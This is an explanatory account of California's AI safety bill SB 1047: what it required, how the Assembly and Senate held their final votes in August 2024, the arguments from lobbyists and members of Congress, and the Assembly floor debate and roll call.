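# The final votes on California's SB 1047 in the Assembly and Senate, August 2024

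## What SB 1047 required by late August 2024 and how a California bill gets its final votes

California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) would have required developers of the most expensive artificial intelligence models to take precautions against catastrophes such as mass-casualty weapons attacks. Its author was Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, and its formal title was the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act ("frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable models of the day). The State Assembly, the larger house of the legislature, passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August 2024. The State Senate accepted the Assembly's changes by 30 to 9 the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed the bill on 29 September.

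Democrats held enough seats in both houses to pass any ordinary bill without Republican votes. Ballotpedia's *California State Assembly elections, 2024* lists 62 Democrats, 17 Republicans and one vacancy in the 80-seat Assembly before that November's election. The seat had been vacant since May, when the Republican Vince Fong resigned after winning a seat in Congress, according to Ballotpedia's *Vince Fong*. California Target Book's *California Legislature* lists 31 Democrats and 9 Republicans in the 40-seat Senate.

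Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024, and the Senate first passed it in May by 32 to 1. Three Assembly committees approved it between 18 June and 15 August, according to the log of actions in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The text changed five times in the Assembly, the last two times on 19 and 22 August, and both houses took their final votes on the 22 August version.

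### What the bill required

Most of the obligations fell on the developer of a "covered model". To qualify under the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a model had to be trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), and that computing power had to cost more than $100 million. The cost was the developer's reasonable estimate, based on average cloud prices when training began.

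The bill's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million are equivalent when computing costs one dollar per 10^18 operations. As long as cloud computing costs more than that, any model trained with more than 10^26 operations also costs more than $100 million, so the operations threshold determines which models are covered. Once the price falls below that, the dollar threshold does. At 50 cents per 10^18 operations, for example, a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations would cost $75 million and would not be covered. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency was to reset the operations threshold by regulation, while the dollar thresholds would rise only with inflation.

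A company could also come under the bill by fine-tuning somebody else's model, which means training it further on additional data. If the company fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, the result was a new covered model and the company took on a developer's duties for it. Below that level, the result could still be a "covered model derivative", a category that also included plain copies and copies combined with other software. Several of the original developer's duties also applied to derivatives. The clause on smaller fine-tuning jobs describes copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million, so on a literal reading a fine-tune costing $10 million or less falls into neither category. It is hard to tell from the text whether the drafters intended this.

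The harms that developers had to guard against went by the name "critical harm". A covered model or a derivative had to cause or "materially enable" one of these:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, with mass casualties as the result
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carried out or gave precise instructions for
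- mass casualties or damage on the same scale from a model acting with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity

The bill did not specify how many casualties counted as "mass casualties". It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find in other public sources. It also excluded harm from a combination of programs if the covered model had not materially contributed to the combination's ability to cause that harm.

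Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and switching off the model and every derivative under the developer's control. The definition did not cover copies in other people's hands, which matters for models that anyone can download. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol that set out how it would test for critical harm, what safeguards it would use, and when it would order a shutdown. The protocol had to be specific enough for a third party to check whether the developer was following it. The public would get a redacted copy, and the state attorney general could ask for the full one.

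Before releasing the model or using it for much beyond training and testing, the developer had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to build in safeguards. The bill prohibited release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

"Reasonable care" is the ordinary standard of negligence law, and courts have considerable discretion in applying it. The bill listed four factors for a court to weigh, none of them conclusive: the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of other developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks. A company whose precautions fell well behind its competitors' would therefore have found it harder to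 show that it had taken reasonable care.

From 1 January 2026, the bill required developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted audit report. The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign an annual statement of compliance. Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. An incident meant a model acting on its own other than at a user's request, theft or escape of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), failure of important controls, or unauthorised use to cause critical harm. An event counted only if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Operators of large computing clusters had to identify customers buying enough capacity to train a covered model.

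The attorney general could sue over any violation, even one that endangered no one, such as publishing a safety protocol late, and ask for an injunction, damages or both. The largest penalties applied only from 2026 on, and only where a violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. For a first violation, they were capped at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for later ones at 30 percent. For a model just over the bill's cost threshold, those caps came to about $10 million and $30 million.

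The bill barred developers from stopping employees who wanted to tell the attorney general or the state labor commissioner about a breach of its safety duties, and from retaliating against those who did. This protection extended to contractors and unpaid advisers working on these risks. It also applied to warnings about an unreasonable risk of critical harm from a model too small to be covered by the bill, even if the employer had broken no law. Developers also had to run an anonymous internal channel for complaints and give the person who complained monthly updates.

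The bill also called for CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster meant to widen access to computing power and housed at the University of California if possible. It required only a plan for the cluster, which a consortium of 14 members would write by 1 January 2026. This part of the bill would take effect only if a state budget set aside money for it.

In April, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024) described a bill that would create a state entity to oversee the development of these models. By the summer that entity was the Frontier Model Division, and developers would have to certify their compliance to it under penalty of perjury. The successive official summaries in CalMatters' *SB 1047* show that the August amendments deleted the division and the perjury clause. Developers would now submit their statement of compliance to the attorney general. The amendments kept a nine-member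 Board of Frontier Models to approve the Government Operations Agency's regulations, but removed the labor commissioner's power to sue. The ban on release had applied where there was an unreasonable risk that a model "can" cause a critical harm, and now applied where there was an unreasonable risk that it "will". Not every change favoured developers, as the amendments also moved the first compulsory audits from 2028 to 2026.

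### How the final votes work

*California Constitution, Article IV, § 8* sets three conditions that each house must meet separately to pass a bill. The house must read the bill by title on three different days. The bill's final wording must be published online and distributed to members at least 72 hours before the vote. A majority of the house's membership must vote for the bill in a roll call, which officially records how each member voted.

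The first two readings are mostly formal. The first marks a bill's arrival in the house. At the second, which follows the committees' work, the house adopts their amendments, as it did for SB 1047 on 19 August. Members debate the bill and vote on passage at third reading. They can still amend it then, as they did with SB 1047 on 22 August, but the bill goes back to the list of bills awaiting third reading and the 72 hours start again.

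The Assembly's standing rules for 2023–24, in the California State Assembly's *Bill Text*, prohibit most floor amendments in the last seven days before the final recess unless two-thirds of those voting agree to suspend the rule. By 28 August, members were therefore in practice choosing between the 22 August text and no bill.

A senator cannot present a bill in the Assembly, so an Assembly member presents it as floor manager. Steve Bennett, a Democrat, did this for SB 1047. The floor manager may speak for five minutes to open the debate and five to close it, and every other member may speak once for up to five minutes. Members then vote using switches at their desks, and an electronic system records the ayes and noes.

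To pass, a bill needs yes votes from a majority of all the seats in each chamber, however many members vote. The California Budget & Policy Center gives the figures as 41 votes in the Assembly and 21 in the Senate. A bill that gets 40 yes votes in the Assembly therefore fails even if nobody votes against it. Vacant seats count toward the total, so a bill still needed 41 votes in August 2024, when only 79 people could vote in the Assembly.

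So not voting has the same effect on passage as voting no, since either way the bill has one fewer possible yes. Official roll calls, however, list members who did not vote separately, under "no vote recorded", without giving a reason. A member listed there may have been at home ill, may have stepped out of the room, or may have been present but did not vote.

The last of these is against the California State Assembly's rules, which require every member in the chamber to vote unless the house excuses them. A member who refuses after the Speaker's request can face public censure. In practice, the rule seems to be applied much more loosely. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) for 28 August shows that 77 members answered the morning roll and two were on leave because of illness. Later that day a hospital bill, SB 1432, passed by 56 votes to none, so at least 21 members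 who had been present that morning had no vote recorded on it. Some may have been out of the room, but it is hard to believe that all of them were. The Journal names only the members who voted aye or no, so readers have to work out who didn't vote by elimination.

A bill that falls short at first can still pass. Before the presiding officer announces the result, any member can move a "call of the Assembly". If the motion carries, the sergeant at arms locks the doors and sends for absent members, and the house can take up other business while the vote stays open. This gives the bill's supporters time to gather the votes it still needs.

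After the result is announced, and until the Assembly adjourns for the day, a member who was away for the vote may add theirs and a member who voted may change it, provided that nobody objects and the outcome stays the same. A bill that needs 41 ayes and receives 45 can therefore lose up to four. The Journal for 28 August records several such changes on other bills, all from "Aye" to "Not Voting". Assembly Members Rodriguez and Valencia both made that change on AB 2801, a bill about tenancies, and the printed list of 52 ayes leaves them out. A published roll call thus shows members' positions at the end of the day, which may differ from the count when the vote closed.

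A Senate bill that the Assembly has amended must go back to the Senate, because both houses have to pass the same text. Senators then vote on whether to accept the Assembly's amendments, which is called concurrence. SB 1047 had been amended five times since the Senate passed it in May, so this vote was more than a formality. Concurrence again required a constitutional majority, which is 21 votes in the Senate. Concurrence items belong to "unfinished business", which the California State Senate's *Senate Daily File* (2024) for 29 August places ahead of third readings. Senators vote by voice in a roll call. A transcript of a vote on another bill in CalMatters' *Senate Floor* shows the secretary reading the names, then the presiding officer asking for the absent members again and announcing the count and that the house has concurred.

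Concurrence is the last vote before a bill goes to the governor. Staff check the bill and print it in its final form, a step called enrolment. The front page of the enrolled SB 1047 has lines for the Secretary of the Senate and the Chief Clerk of the Assembly to certify the dates it passed, and a blank for the governor's office to note the hour of receipt. The governor then had until 30 September to sign or veto the bill, and two-thirds of each house could override a veto.

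*California Constitution, Article IV, Section 10* bars either house from passing a bill on or after 1 September of an even-numbered year, with exceptions such as tax levies, urgency measures and bills that the governor has vetoed. Saturday, 31 August 2024 was therefore the last day either house could pass SB 1047. The Assembly took it up on Wednesday, 28 August. If members had amended it again that afternoon, the 72-hour rule would have delayed the Assembly's vote and the Senate's concurrence until the last hours of the session.

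## The arguments put to Assembly members before the vote, 15 to 27 August

The Assembly Appropriations Committee approved SB 1047 on 15 August, and the full Assembly voted on 28 August. Between the two votes, both sides addressed much of their public argument to Governor Newsom rather than to Assembly members. Opponents also wrote to the Assembly. Two members of Congress wrote to its Speaker, Robert Rivas, OpenAI copied Assembly members on a letter to Wiener, and the California Chamber of Commerce sent out a floor alert, a short sheet urging members to vote no.

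In Sacramento, a bill's "sponsors" are the outside groups that promote it. An analysis for the California Assembly's privacy committee listed three: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and the youth group Encode Justice. The opponents it listed were trade associations, including the Chamber, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress.

### The Democrats in Congress

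On the day of the committee vote, eight California Democrats in the US House of Representatives asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, which the Assembly had not yet passed. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* lists them as Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. They argued that methods for understanding AI risk were "still in their infancy", and that the bill focused on extreme misuse and neglected disinformation and deepfakes. They saw "very little public safety benefit" in it. Wiener replied the same day that, apart from the TikTok ban, Congress had passed no major technology regulation "since computers used floppy disks", according to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*.

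Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, who represented San Francisco, came out against the bill on 16 August. She called it "well-intentioned but ill-informed" and "more harmful than helpful", according to Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024). CalChamber's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* (2024) quotes her as wanting legislation that would let small entrepreneurs and academia dominate, "not big tech".

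The eight had written before the committee amended the bill, so a wavering member could have supposed that the changes met their concerns. On 19 August, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) thanked Wiener and the Assembly for the changes but told Rivas that the bill "should not be approved by the Legislature". They drew on Lofgren's expertise as the senior Democrat on the House science committee. The standards and tests the bill depended on were underdeveloped, they wrote, so there was no evidence to justify such a restrictive law. They preferred to prevent AI-assisted weapons through federal controls on the physical tools needed to build them. They also argued that a California restriction on releasing a model openly would achieve little if someone could release it in another state and Californians could download it.

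They did not reject everything. They would have supported CalCompute and the whistleblower protections, and they praised the new public reporting requirements.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice replied to Pelosi and the eight House members in *Setting the Record Straight*, the week after their statements. He argued that leading companies had already promised the White House to do much of this testing, and that managing a risk should not wait for perfect information about it. He agreed that deepfakes needed legislation but said that other bills should deal with them. He also cited the National Institute of Standards and Technology's July guidance on foundation models. The Chamber's floor alert cited what seems to be the same document, which it correctly called a draft, as proof that the federal government was acting and California did not need to.

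### Whether to leave it to Washington

OpenAI relied almost entirely on this argument. On 21 August its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener, copying Newsom, the Senate leader Mike McGuire and the members of the Assembly. OpenAI (2024) argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks were matters of national security, that federal agencies had the expertise to handle them, and that states competing for the same few specialists would dilute that expertise. It added that a "patchwork of state laws" would weaken the country against China, but that states could usefully legislate on narrower subjects such as bias in hiring.

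Wiener said on Monday, 26 August that he probably would not have proposed SB 1047 if Congress had acted, but that Congress was paralysed, CalMatters reported. Gandhi added that Congress could override a state law whenever it passed its own.

The dispute was therefore mostly about what would happen in the meantime. OpenAI listed three bills in Congress that it supported: one to back the new US AI Safety Institute, one to widen access to research computing and one on AI education. As OpenAI described them, none would have required developers to test models for catastrophic risk. Lofgren and Eshoo were in a more awkward position, since they had fought federal attempts to override California's privacy and clean-air laws. They said the federal interest was greater here, partly because AI would require international agreements that only the federal government could negotiate.

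### Anthropic's qualified approval

Anthropic, another San Francisco developer, wrote to Newsom on the same day as OpenAI but was more favorable to the bill. In July it had declined to support the bill without substantial changes. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, now wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that the company was "not certain of this".

Anthropic (2024) mainly stressed transparency. It said that several companies already had safety protocols, but others had none or were vague about them, and nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its tests. The bill would require each company to have a protocol and be honest about the results, but let it decide the details. Linking liability to the quality of the protocol would also give companies a reason to invest in the science of reducing risk. Amodei accepted that national security might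 in theory be a federal matter but doubted that Congress would act in time. He expected serious potential for misuse in perhaps one to three years.

The letter also included criticisms that opponents could quote. Amodei worried about how the state agency's rules, the compulsory audits and the "reasonable care" standard would interact, and about the attorney general's power to seek injunctions before any harm occurred. He thought the deadlines for reporting incidents were too short and the whistleblower protections were open to abuse. He also blamed some of the opposition on the bill's supporters, who he said had been slow to take the bill's unnecessary burdens seriously.

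CalMatters counted Anthropic among the bill's supporters. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* also did so at one point, but then noted that Amodei's letter did not endorse the bill, which is closer to what he wrote.

### Startups and open models

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) had told Wiener on 2 August that the bill would hinder investment and put arbitrary obstacles in the way of a competitive industry. Supporters usually replied that the bill covered only models costing more than $100 million to train, which left out nearly every startup. Opponents answered that startups, small businesses and academics build on large models trained by others, so they would suffer if liability made the large developers stop sharing those models, even if the bill did not cover them directly. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024),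 sent to members on 23 August, made this argument at length.

The Chamber compared the developer to an engine designer who must guarantee that nobody will ever build a dangerous car around the engine. It gave the example of a third party that fine-tunes a model on weapons data the developer never used. Researchers and students from seven University of California campuses, and postdoctoral researchers and graduate students from Stanford and the University of Southern California, also signed a statement against the bill. The computer scientist Andrew Ng said in KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'* that if there were fewer open models, fewer outsiders could study them and spot problems, which would reduce safety.

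Gandhi replied that a company spending more than $10 million on fine-tuning would take over responsibility from the original developer, and that the shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control. Both points are right, but they do not fully answer the Chamber's example. Somebody who wanted to remove a model's safeguards would probably spend far less than $10 million, and several of the original developer's duties would then still apply to the altered copy, so a company such as Meta, which lets anyone download its models, had reason to worry.

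The engine comparison was also wrong because the bill required reasonable care and did not make a developer "automatically liable" for whatever a stranger did. The alert criticized the bill for including automated phishing campaigns in "critical harm", but under the final text a phishing campaign would have counted only if it did harm on a catastrophic scale.

Lofgren and Eshoo raised a different worry about small firms, that if only a few very large companies had to comply, those companies might shape the rules to protect themselves. Some opponents went further and called the whole bill a scheme by the big AI companies, a claim that became hard to maintain once OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed it.

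### Whether companies would leave

The eight House members warned of "a real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release models in California. OpenAI repeated the warning and added that engineers would leave. CalMatters reported that Wiener called this argument "tired" and recalled that people had said the same about the state's net neutrality and data privacy laws in 2018.

Gandhi answered more specifically that the bill applied to any company doing business in California, so moving a company's headquarters to Texas would not exempt it. To avoid the bill, the company would have to give up the whole state market, which he compared to the world's fifth-largest economy. This answers the threat to relocate well, but it is weaker against the possibility that a company might keep selling a model in California without releasing it for public download, the outcome the researchers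 feared.

### Late endorsements and the question of money

Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, endorsed the bill on 26 August. He posted that it was "a tough call" but that California "should probably pass" the bill, and he compared it to the regulation of any other product that could endanger the public, according to Fortune (2024). Wiener told KQED that he and Musk were not fans of each other but had common ground on AI safety. Musk's endorsement was useful to Wiener because critics had presented the bill as an attack on technology by regulators.

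On 7 August, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) had told Newsom, McGuire and Rivas in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* that the bill was the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists in the field, said at a briefing in the week of the vote that companies could not be left to "grade their own homework". Communications of the ACM's *California's AI Act Vetoed* lists as opponents Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, who were concerned about access to open models. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported the bill, though the union letter that Astral Codex Ten describes went to the governor. San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, usually an ally of Wiener, wanted more consultation first.

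Supporters suspected that money was behind the opposition from members of Congress. A Guardian opinion piece, published after the veto and strongly in favour of the bill, put the industry's contributions to Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna at more than $4 million, nearly $1 million of it from Google. It also noted that an Andreessen Horowitz partner was the first to publish the eight members' letter. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action spoke of a "multi-million dollar campaign" by wealthy technology companies. Neither figure measures spending on lobbying the Assembly, and the contributions went to politicians who had no vote on the bill. Pelosi, whose daughter might run against Wiener for Pelosi's seat, told KQED on 29 August that her opposition had "nothing to do with elections".

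### The polls

Both sides told legislators that the public agreed with them. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found in July that 59 percent of Californians supported the bill and 20 percent opposed it. Republicans also supported it, by 44 percent to 33. The question in the institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) gave the supporters' case about cyberattacks and biological weapons, then the critics' worry that the law would hurt small and open-source developers most.

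A second survey by the institute, of 1,000 voters on 4 and 5 August, found 65 percent support. Those voters were judging a stricter bill than the one that reached the floor. According to the AI Policy Institute's *Poll*, they opposed abolishing the Frontier Model Division, which the committee abolished ten days later. Gandhi instead cited a higher figure, 77 percent, from the *California Likely Voter Survey*, and told the House members that they disagreed with their own constituents.

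In a California Chamber of Commerce poll, 46 percent of respondents opposed the bill. A forum user reproduced part of the question in *Tech Industry Uses Push Poll to Stop California AI Bill* (sl8, 2024). Respondents heard that small startups might pay "tens of millions of dollars in fines" if they failed to carry out "orders from state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave the state. Only companies that had spent very large sums on computing power could face fines on that scale, so "small" was misleading. Wiener said he had never seen a more "manipulative push poll question", and a Democratic strategist told The American Prospect it was surprising how few people had opposed the bill after hearing the question.

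The poll appears to be the one in Bold Decision's *August 2024 California Statewide Survey* (2024), an online survey of 1,005 likely voters from 9 to 12 August. Another finding was more useful to opponents, because 51 percent said the federal government would best handle AI policy and 25 percent said state government would. A voter could hold that view and still want California to act while Congress did not, as Wiener did.

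Opponents could fairly object that groups sympathetic to the bill had paid for or run the favourable polls. In September, after the Assembly had voted, the institute wrote new questions with a critic of the bill and still found 62 percent in favour, which suggests that the July wording had not produced the majority.

### Expectations about the vote

There is little evidence that either side expected a close result. Wiener told KQED that he had made the August changes largely to improve the bill's chances with lawmakers and with Newsom, so he may not have taken the votes for granted. Opponents were already appealing to Newsom. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) asked him on 22 August to veto the bill "should it pass". On 27 August, the day before the floor vote, eight groups, including the Chamber of Progress and the Bay Area Council, made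 the same request without the condition, in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024). The number of letters addressed to Newsom suggests that many opponents saw him as their better chance, though even those who thought they could win in the Assembly would have had reason to write to him as a precaution.

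## The Assembly debate and vote, 28 August

The Assembly took up SB 1047 at about 3:30 p.m. on Wednesday, 28 August. Members dealt with 193 items that day, according to the majority leader, Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, and on many of them a single member spoke for a minute or less before the vote. Five members spoke on SB 1047, all in favour.

The Assembly's Journal lists SB 1047 between 3:33 p.m., when Stephanie Nguyen took the chair, and 3:48, when Jim Wood, who presided for most of the day, took it back. These times can't be exact, because CalMatters' floor transcript, which gives no times, has Wood in the chair when the item opens, handing over so that he can speak, and presiding again before the debate ends. But the speeches come to a little under 2,000 words, perhaps 12 minutes at an ordinary pace, so 15 minutes is about right for the speeches and the vote together.

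### Bennett's opening

Steve Bennett, the floor manager, told members that Senator Scott Wiener was in the chamber, then gave a short opening speech. He said AI could do enormous good but could also cause problems "beyond our ability to even imagine". He called the bill "the lightest touch you could possibly come up with" and said it only required companies to do their own due diligence to make sure their models were safe. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Wiener's office, quoted Wiener the same day calling the bill "a light touch, commonsense measure", so this was probably an agreed line.

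Bennett's best argument concerned the companies' promises. According to LAist's *California's big AI regulation bill*, major AI companies had voluntarily agreed over the previous year with the White House and with leaders in Germany, South Korea and the United Kingdom to test their models for dangerous capabilities. Bennett imagined a company explaining afterwards that it had rushed at the last minute, or had planned to do the review two months after the launch. The bill addressed this by requiring the assessment before release.

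"Due diligence" is a fair name for the core of the bill. Developers would write their own safety protocols, choose their own tests, and could release a model without anyone's permission. Under the bill's final text, their first statement of compliance was not due until 30 days after release.

Bennett's description left out much of what the bill did. The bill also required yearly outside audits, under binding rules from a state agency, and placed some duties on operators of large computing clusters rather than on developers. These operators had to record who was buying enough capacity to train a covered model and how they were paying, keep the records for seven years, and be able to shut down the customer's machines. An operator who failed to do this faced a fine of up to $50,000 for a first violation, and up to $10 million in total for a series of related ones. The bill also voided any contract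 term that shifted a developer's liability to customers in exchange for access to a model. A court was to hold affiliated companies jointly responsible if they had deliberately and unreasonably arranged their structure to avoid liability and that structure would frustrate recovery.

Bennett was even less accurate about enforcement. He said companies would "only be held accountable if an actual catastrophe happens" and would then have to demonstrate that they had done the review. But the attorney general could seek an injunction before anyone was harmed, as Anthropic had complained a week earlier. Bennett may have been thinking of the largest fines, but bodily harm to one person was enough even for those. The bill's text also did not put the burden of proof on the company.

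He also told members that researchers supported the bill. Some very prominent ones did, but others had campaigned against it.

### Four colleagues in support

Devon Mathis, a Republican, spoke next. He described the bill as a matter of corporate social responsibility and said it was time for big tech to play by "some kind of a rule". He also said he was sick of hearing that the bill would stop the growth of technology.

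In part of his speech, Mathis complained that AI companies want to hide what they do while much of the technology world works in the open, and he told them to "go get a patent". This had little to do with SB 1047, which would not have required companies to open up their models and would have let developers redact trade secrets from the protocols they published. The argument over openness had mostly been about whether the bill would discourage companies from sharing models.

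His warning about attacks on power grids and water systems had more support in the bill's text. The bill covered cyberattacks on "critical infrastructure", which it defined as anything whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, public health or safety in the state. Power grids and water systems would surely qualify, but an ordinary blackout would have fallen far short of a critical harm.

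Wood, having given up the chair, admitted that he knew "very little" about AI. He spoke about whether California should wait for the federal government to act, which he said lobbyists had been urging some of his colleagues to do. OpenAI and others had made the same argument in public letters, and Wood's remark is direct evidence that members had also heard it privately. He recalled advice from Ken Cooley, a former member, that a flawed attempt is better than nobody doing anything, and then gave two examples from health care.

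One example was surprise billing, the unexpected charges patients face when a doctor turns out to be outside their insurance network. In Wood's first year, a bill on this failed on the Assembly floor. A bipartisan group spent the following year on another bill, which became law. Wood said the federal government took five years to catch up. The other example was "pay-for-delay", in which brand-name drug makers appeared to be paying generic manufacturers to hold back cheaper versions. Wood said the Federal Trade Commission had known of the practice in 2010, and California had legislated against it with the help of Xavier Becerra, then the state attorney general. The federal government, he said, had still not acted in 2024.

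These are reasonable precedents for a state going first, but they are mixed evidence for Wood's hope that passing SB 1047 might spur Congress to act. By his own account, Congress followed California on only one of the two subjects. Opponents could also have cited the surprise billing law, which passed on a second attempt after another year of work. Neither example counters Lofgren and Eshoo's narrower point that Californians could download an open model released in another state. Wood told people who feared mistakes that the legislature could always adjust the law later, and he called the bill modest.

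Rick Chavez Zbur was the only speaker to read from the bill. He said he supported it because of its definition of critical harm, and he accurately quoted the first part, on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons used "in a manner that results in mass casualties". He then summarized the rest as mass casualties or damage above $500 million "and other things that are similar to that". This left out most of the limits, such as the requirement that a cyberattack hit critical infrastructure and the exclusion for information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere, and made the bill sound slightly broader than it was. He seems to have been trying to show, correctly, that the bill covered only extreme harms.

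The last of the four, Al Muratsuchi, also said that he did not fully understand AI. He had taken notice when one of its "godfathers" made international headlines by calling it a potential threat to all of humanity. He did not say which one, and Wiener's office used the nickname for both Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who supported the bill. The bill dealt with much smaller harms than a threat to all of humanity. Its opening findings mention weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, and an event could count as a critical harm without killing anyone if it did enough damage.

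Muratsuchi was also the only one of the four to raise a doubt of his own. He had met one of the bill's sponsors and asked whether it would drive AI developers out of California. He did not tell the Assembly what the sponsor answered. He said only that this was always a worry when a state regulated before the country did, and that California had to act because Congress had failed to. The bill's supporters had a better reply available, that a company could not escape the bill by moving its headquarters. Muratsuchi may have heard this argument and found it convincing, but the reason he gave for voting yes was Congress's failure to act.

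Bennett, Wood, Zbur and Muratsuchi all relied on that reason. It was a good argument for passing some bill but a weaker one for this bill, since a member who accepted it could still have objected to the attorney general's powers or the effect on open models. Nobody discussed the audits, the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents or the whistleblower protections. Five speeches are limited evidence of why 48 members voted for the bill, but the members who explained their votes were plainly not weighing it clause by clause.

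### Bennett's answers to the opposition

No opponent had spoken, so Bennett used his closing speech to raise the opponents' objections himself and answer them. He went through them quickly, and his answers varied considerably in quality.

On innovation, he said that the bill applied only to the largest companies, those spending more than $100 million on development. He left out the companies that the bill would cover through fine-tuning, but he was right that almost every startup fell outside the bill. He did not address the Chamber of Commerce's reply, sent to members five days earlier, that startups depend on models that larger companies might stop sharing.

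Other critics thought the bill would favour big technology companies. Bennett answered that it would help small ones by creating CalCompute, a new organisation that would make data available to innovators. He overstated what the bill would do. CalCompute was meant to provide computing power, and the bill arranged only for a plan, which depended on money in a state budget, so nobody could have known on the day of the vote whether any startup would ever use it. The plan had to estimate what the computing cluster would cost to build and suggest where the money might come from.

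His answer on liability began with a sound reading of "reasonable care". He said that everybody is already liable under tort law for harm they do through carelessness, and that the bill required developers to make reasonable efforts, not to guarantee that nothing would go wrong or to remove every risk.

Bennett then told members that doing a reasonable review before release would decrease a company's potential liability. The bill contained no such protection. Its duties were "cumulative" with duties under other laws, and it left existing rights and remedies untouched, so a company that complied fully could still face an ordinary negligence suit. Bennett may have meant only that a well-documented review would help a company defend itself in court, which is probably true. But the bill also increased developers' exposure by allowing the attorney general to sue them and by adding new penalties.

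He answered the complaint that the requirements were vague by saying, "Tort law is vague. This is clear." It is hard to see how both statements can be true, because the bill took its central standard from tort law. The bill was specific in some parts, such as the contents of the safety protocol and the deadline for reporting incidents, but less specific in the parts that would decide a lawsuit. Courts would have had to work out what counted as an "unreasonable risk", "materially enabling" a harm, or mass casualties.

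Bennett's weakest answer was on open models, where the opposition's case was strongest. He said that the bill had nothing to do with how somebody else used a developer's AI, and that it applied "while it's in your control". That was true of the shutdown duty and the duty to report incidents involving altered copies, but at release the developer's duty of care extended to derivatives, including copies in other people's hands. The safety protocol had to describe in detail how the developer's tests dealt with later modifications, and the bill expressly listed removing a model's safeguards as one of them. Bennett could reasonably have argued that a company should have to consider what strangers might do with its model, but he told members that the bill did not require it.

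He made a similar argument a moment later, in response to the suggestion that the state should regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying models. Murder is illegal, he said, but gun manufacturers still have a responsibility to make their guns safely. The comparison works only if makers bear some responsibility for what other people do with their products, and he had just said the bill did not involve that kind of responsibility.

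He ended by discussing Congress again, citing the Senate filibuster as a reason not to expect much from it, and said that the public wanted the legislature to act.

Any member who disagreed could have spoken, and members did argue over other bills that day. Josh Hoover, for instance, spoke against a bill to replace disposable camping canisters with refillable ones, saying he would prefer a recycling programme. The 16 members who voted against SB 1047 did not speak on it, and the transcript does not show why. They may have seen no point in debating a bill they could not stop, or may have thought, as the letter-writers had, that the governor was the audience that mattered. Because none of them spoke, nobody corrected Bennett, and members heard the case against the bill only as its floor manager presented it.

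### The roll call

Bennett had also told members that he believed SB 1047 was "a close bill". The way the vote went suggests that he meant it, although nothing in the previous two weeks of lobbying had clearly pointed to a close result. Floor managers also have a motive to call a bill close, since a supporter who thinks it is safe may not bother to vote.

While the roll is open, the presiding officer repeats a set phrase inviting members to vote. The transcript records it three times for most bills that afternoon, but Wood said it eight times on SB 1047 before he closed the roll and announced 41 ayes, the minimum needed to pass, and 9 noes.

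The table compares SB 1047 with the bills immediately before and after it, using the announcements in CalMatters' transcript and the final totals in the Assembly's Journal.

| Bill | Invitations to vote | Announced on the floor | Final total in the Journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 983 (alternative fuels) | 3 | 56–0 | 74–0 |
| SB 984 (public contracts) | 3 | 53–3 | 65–3 |
| SB 1002 (firearms) | 3 | 58–0 | 76–0 |
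| SB 1187 (tribal housing) | 3 | 55–0 | 77–0 |
| **SB 1047 (AI)** | **8** | **41–9** | **48–16** |
| AB 2146 (product safety) | 3 | 50–0 | 77–0 |
| AB 3148 (financial institutions) | 3 | 57–0 | 77–0 |
| AB 51 (childcare) | 3 | 61–0 | 77–0 |

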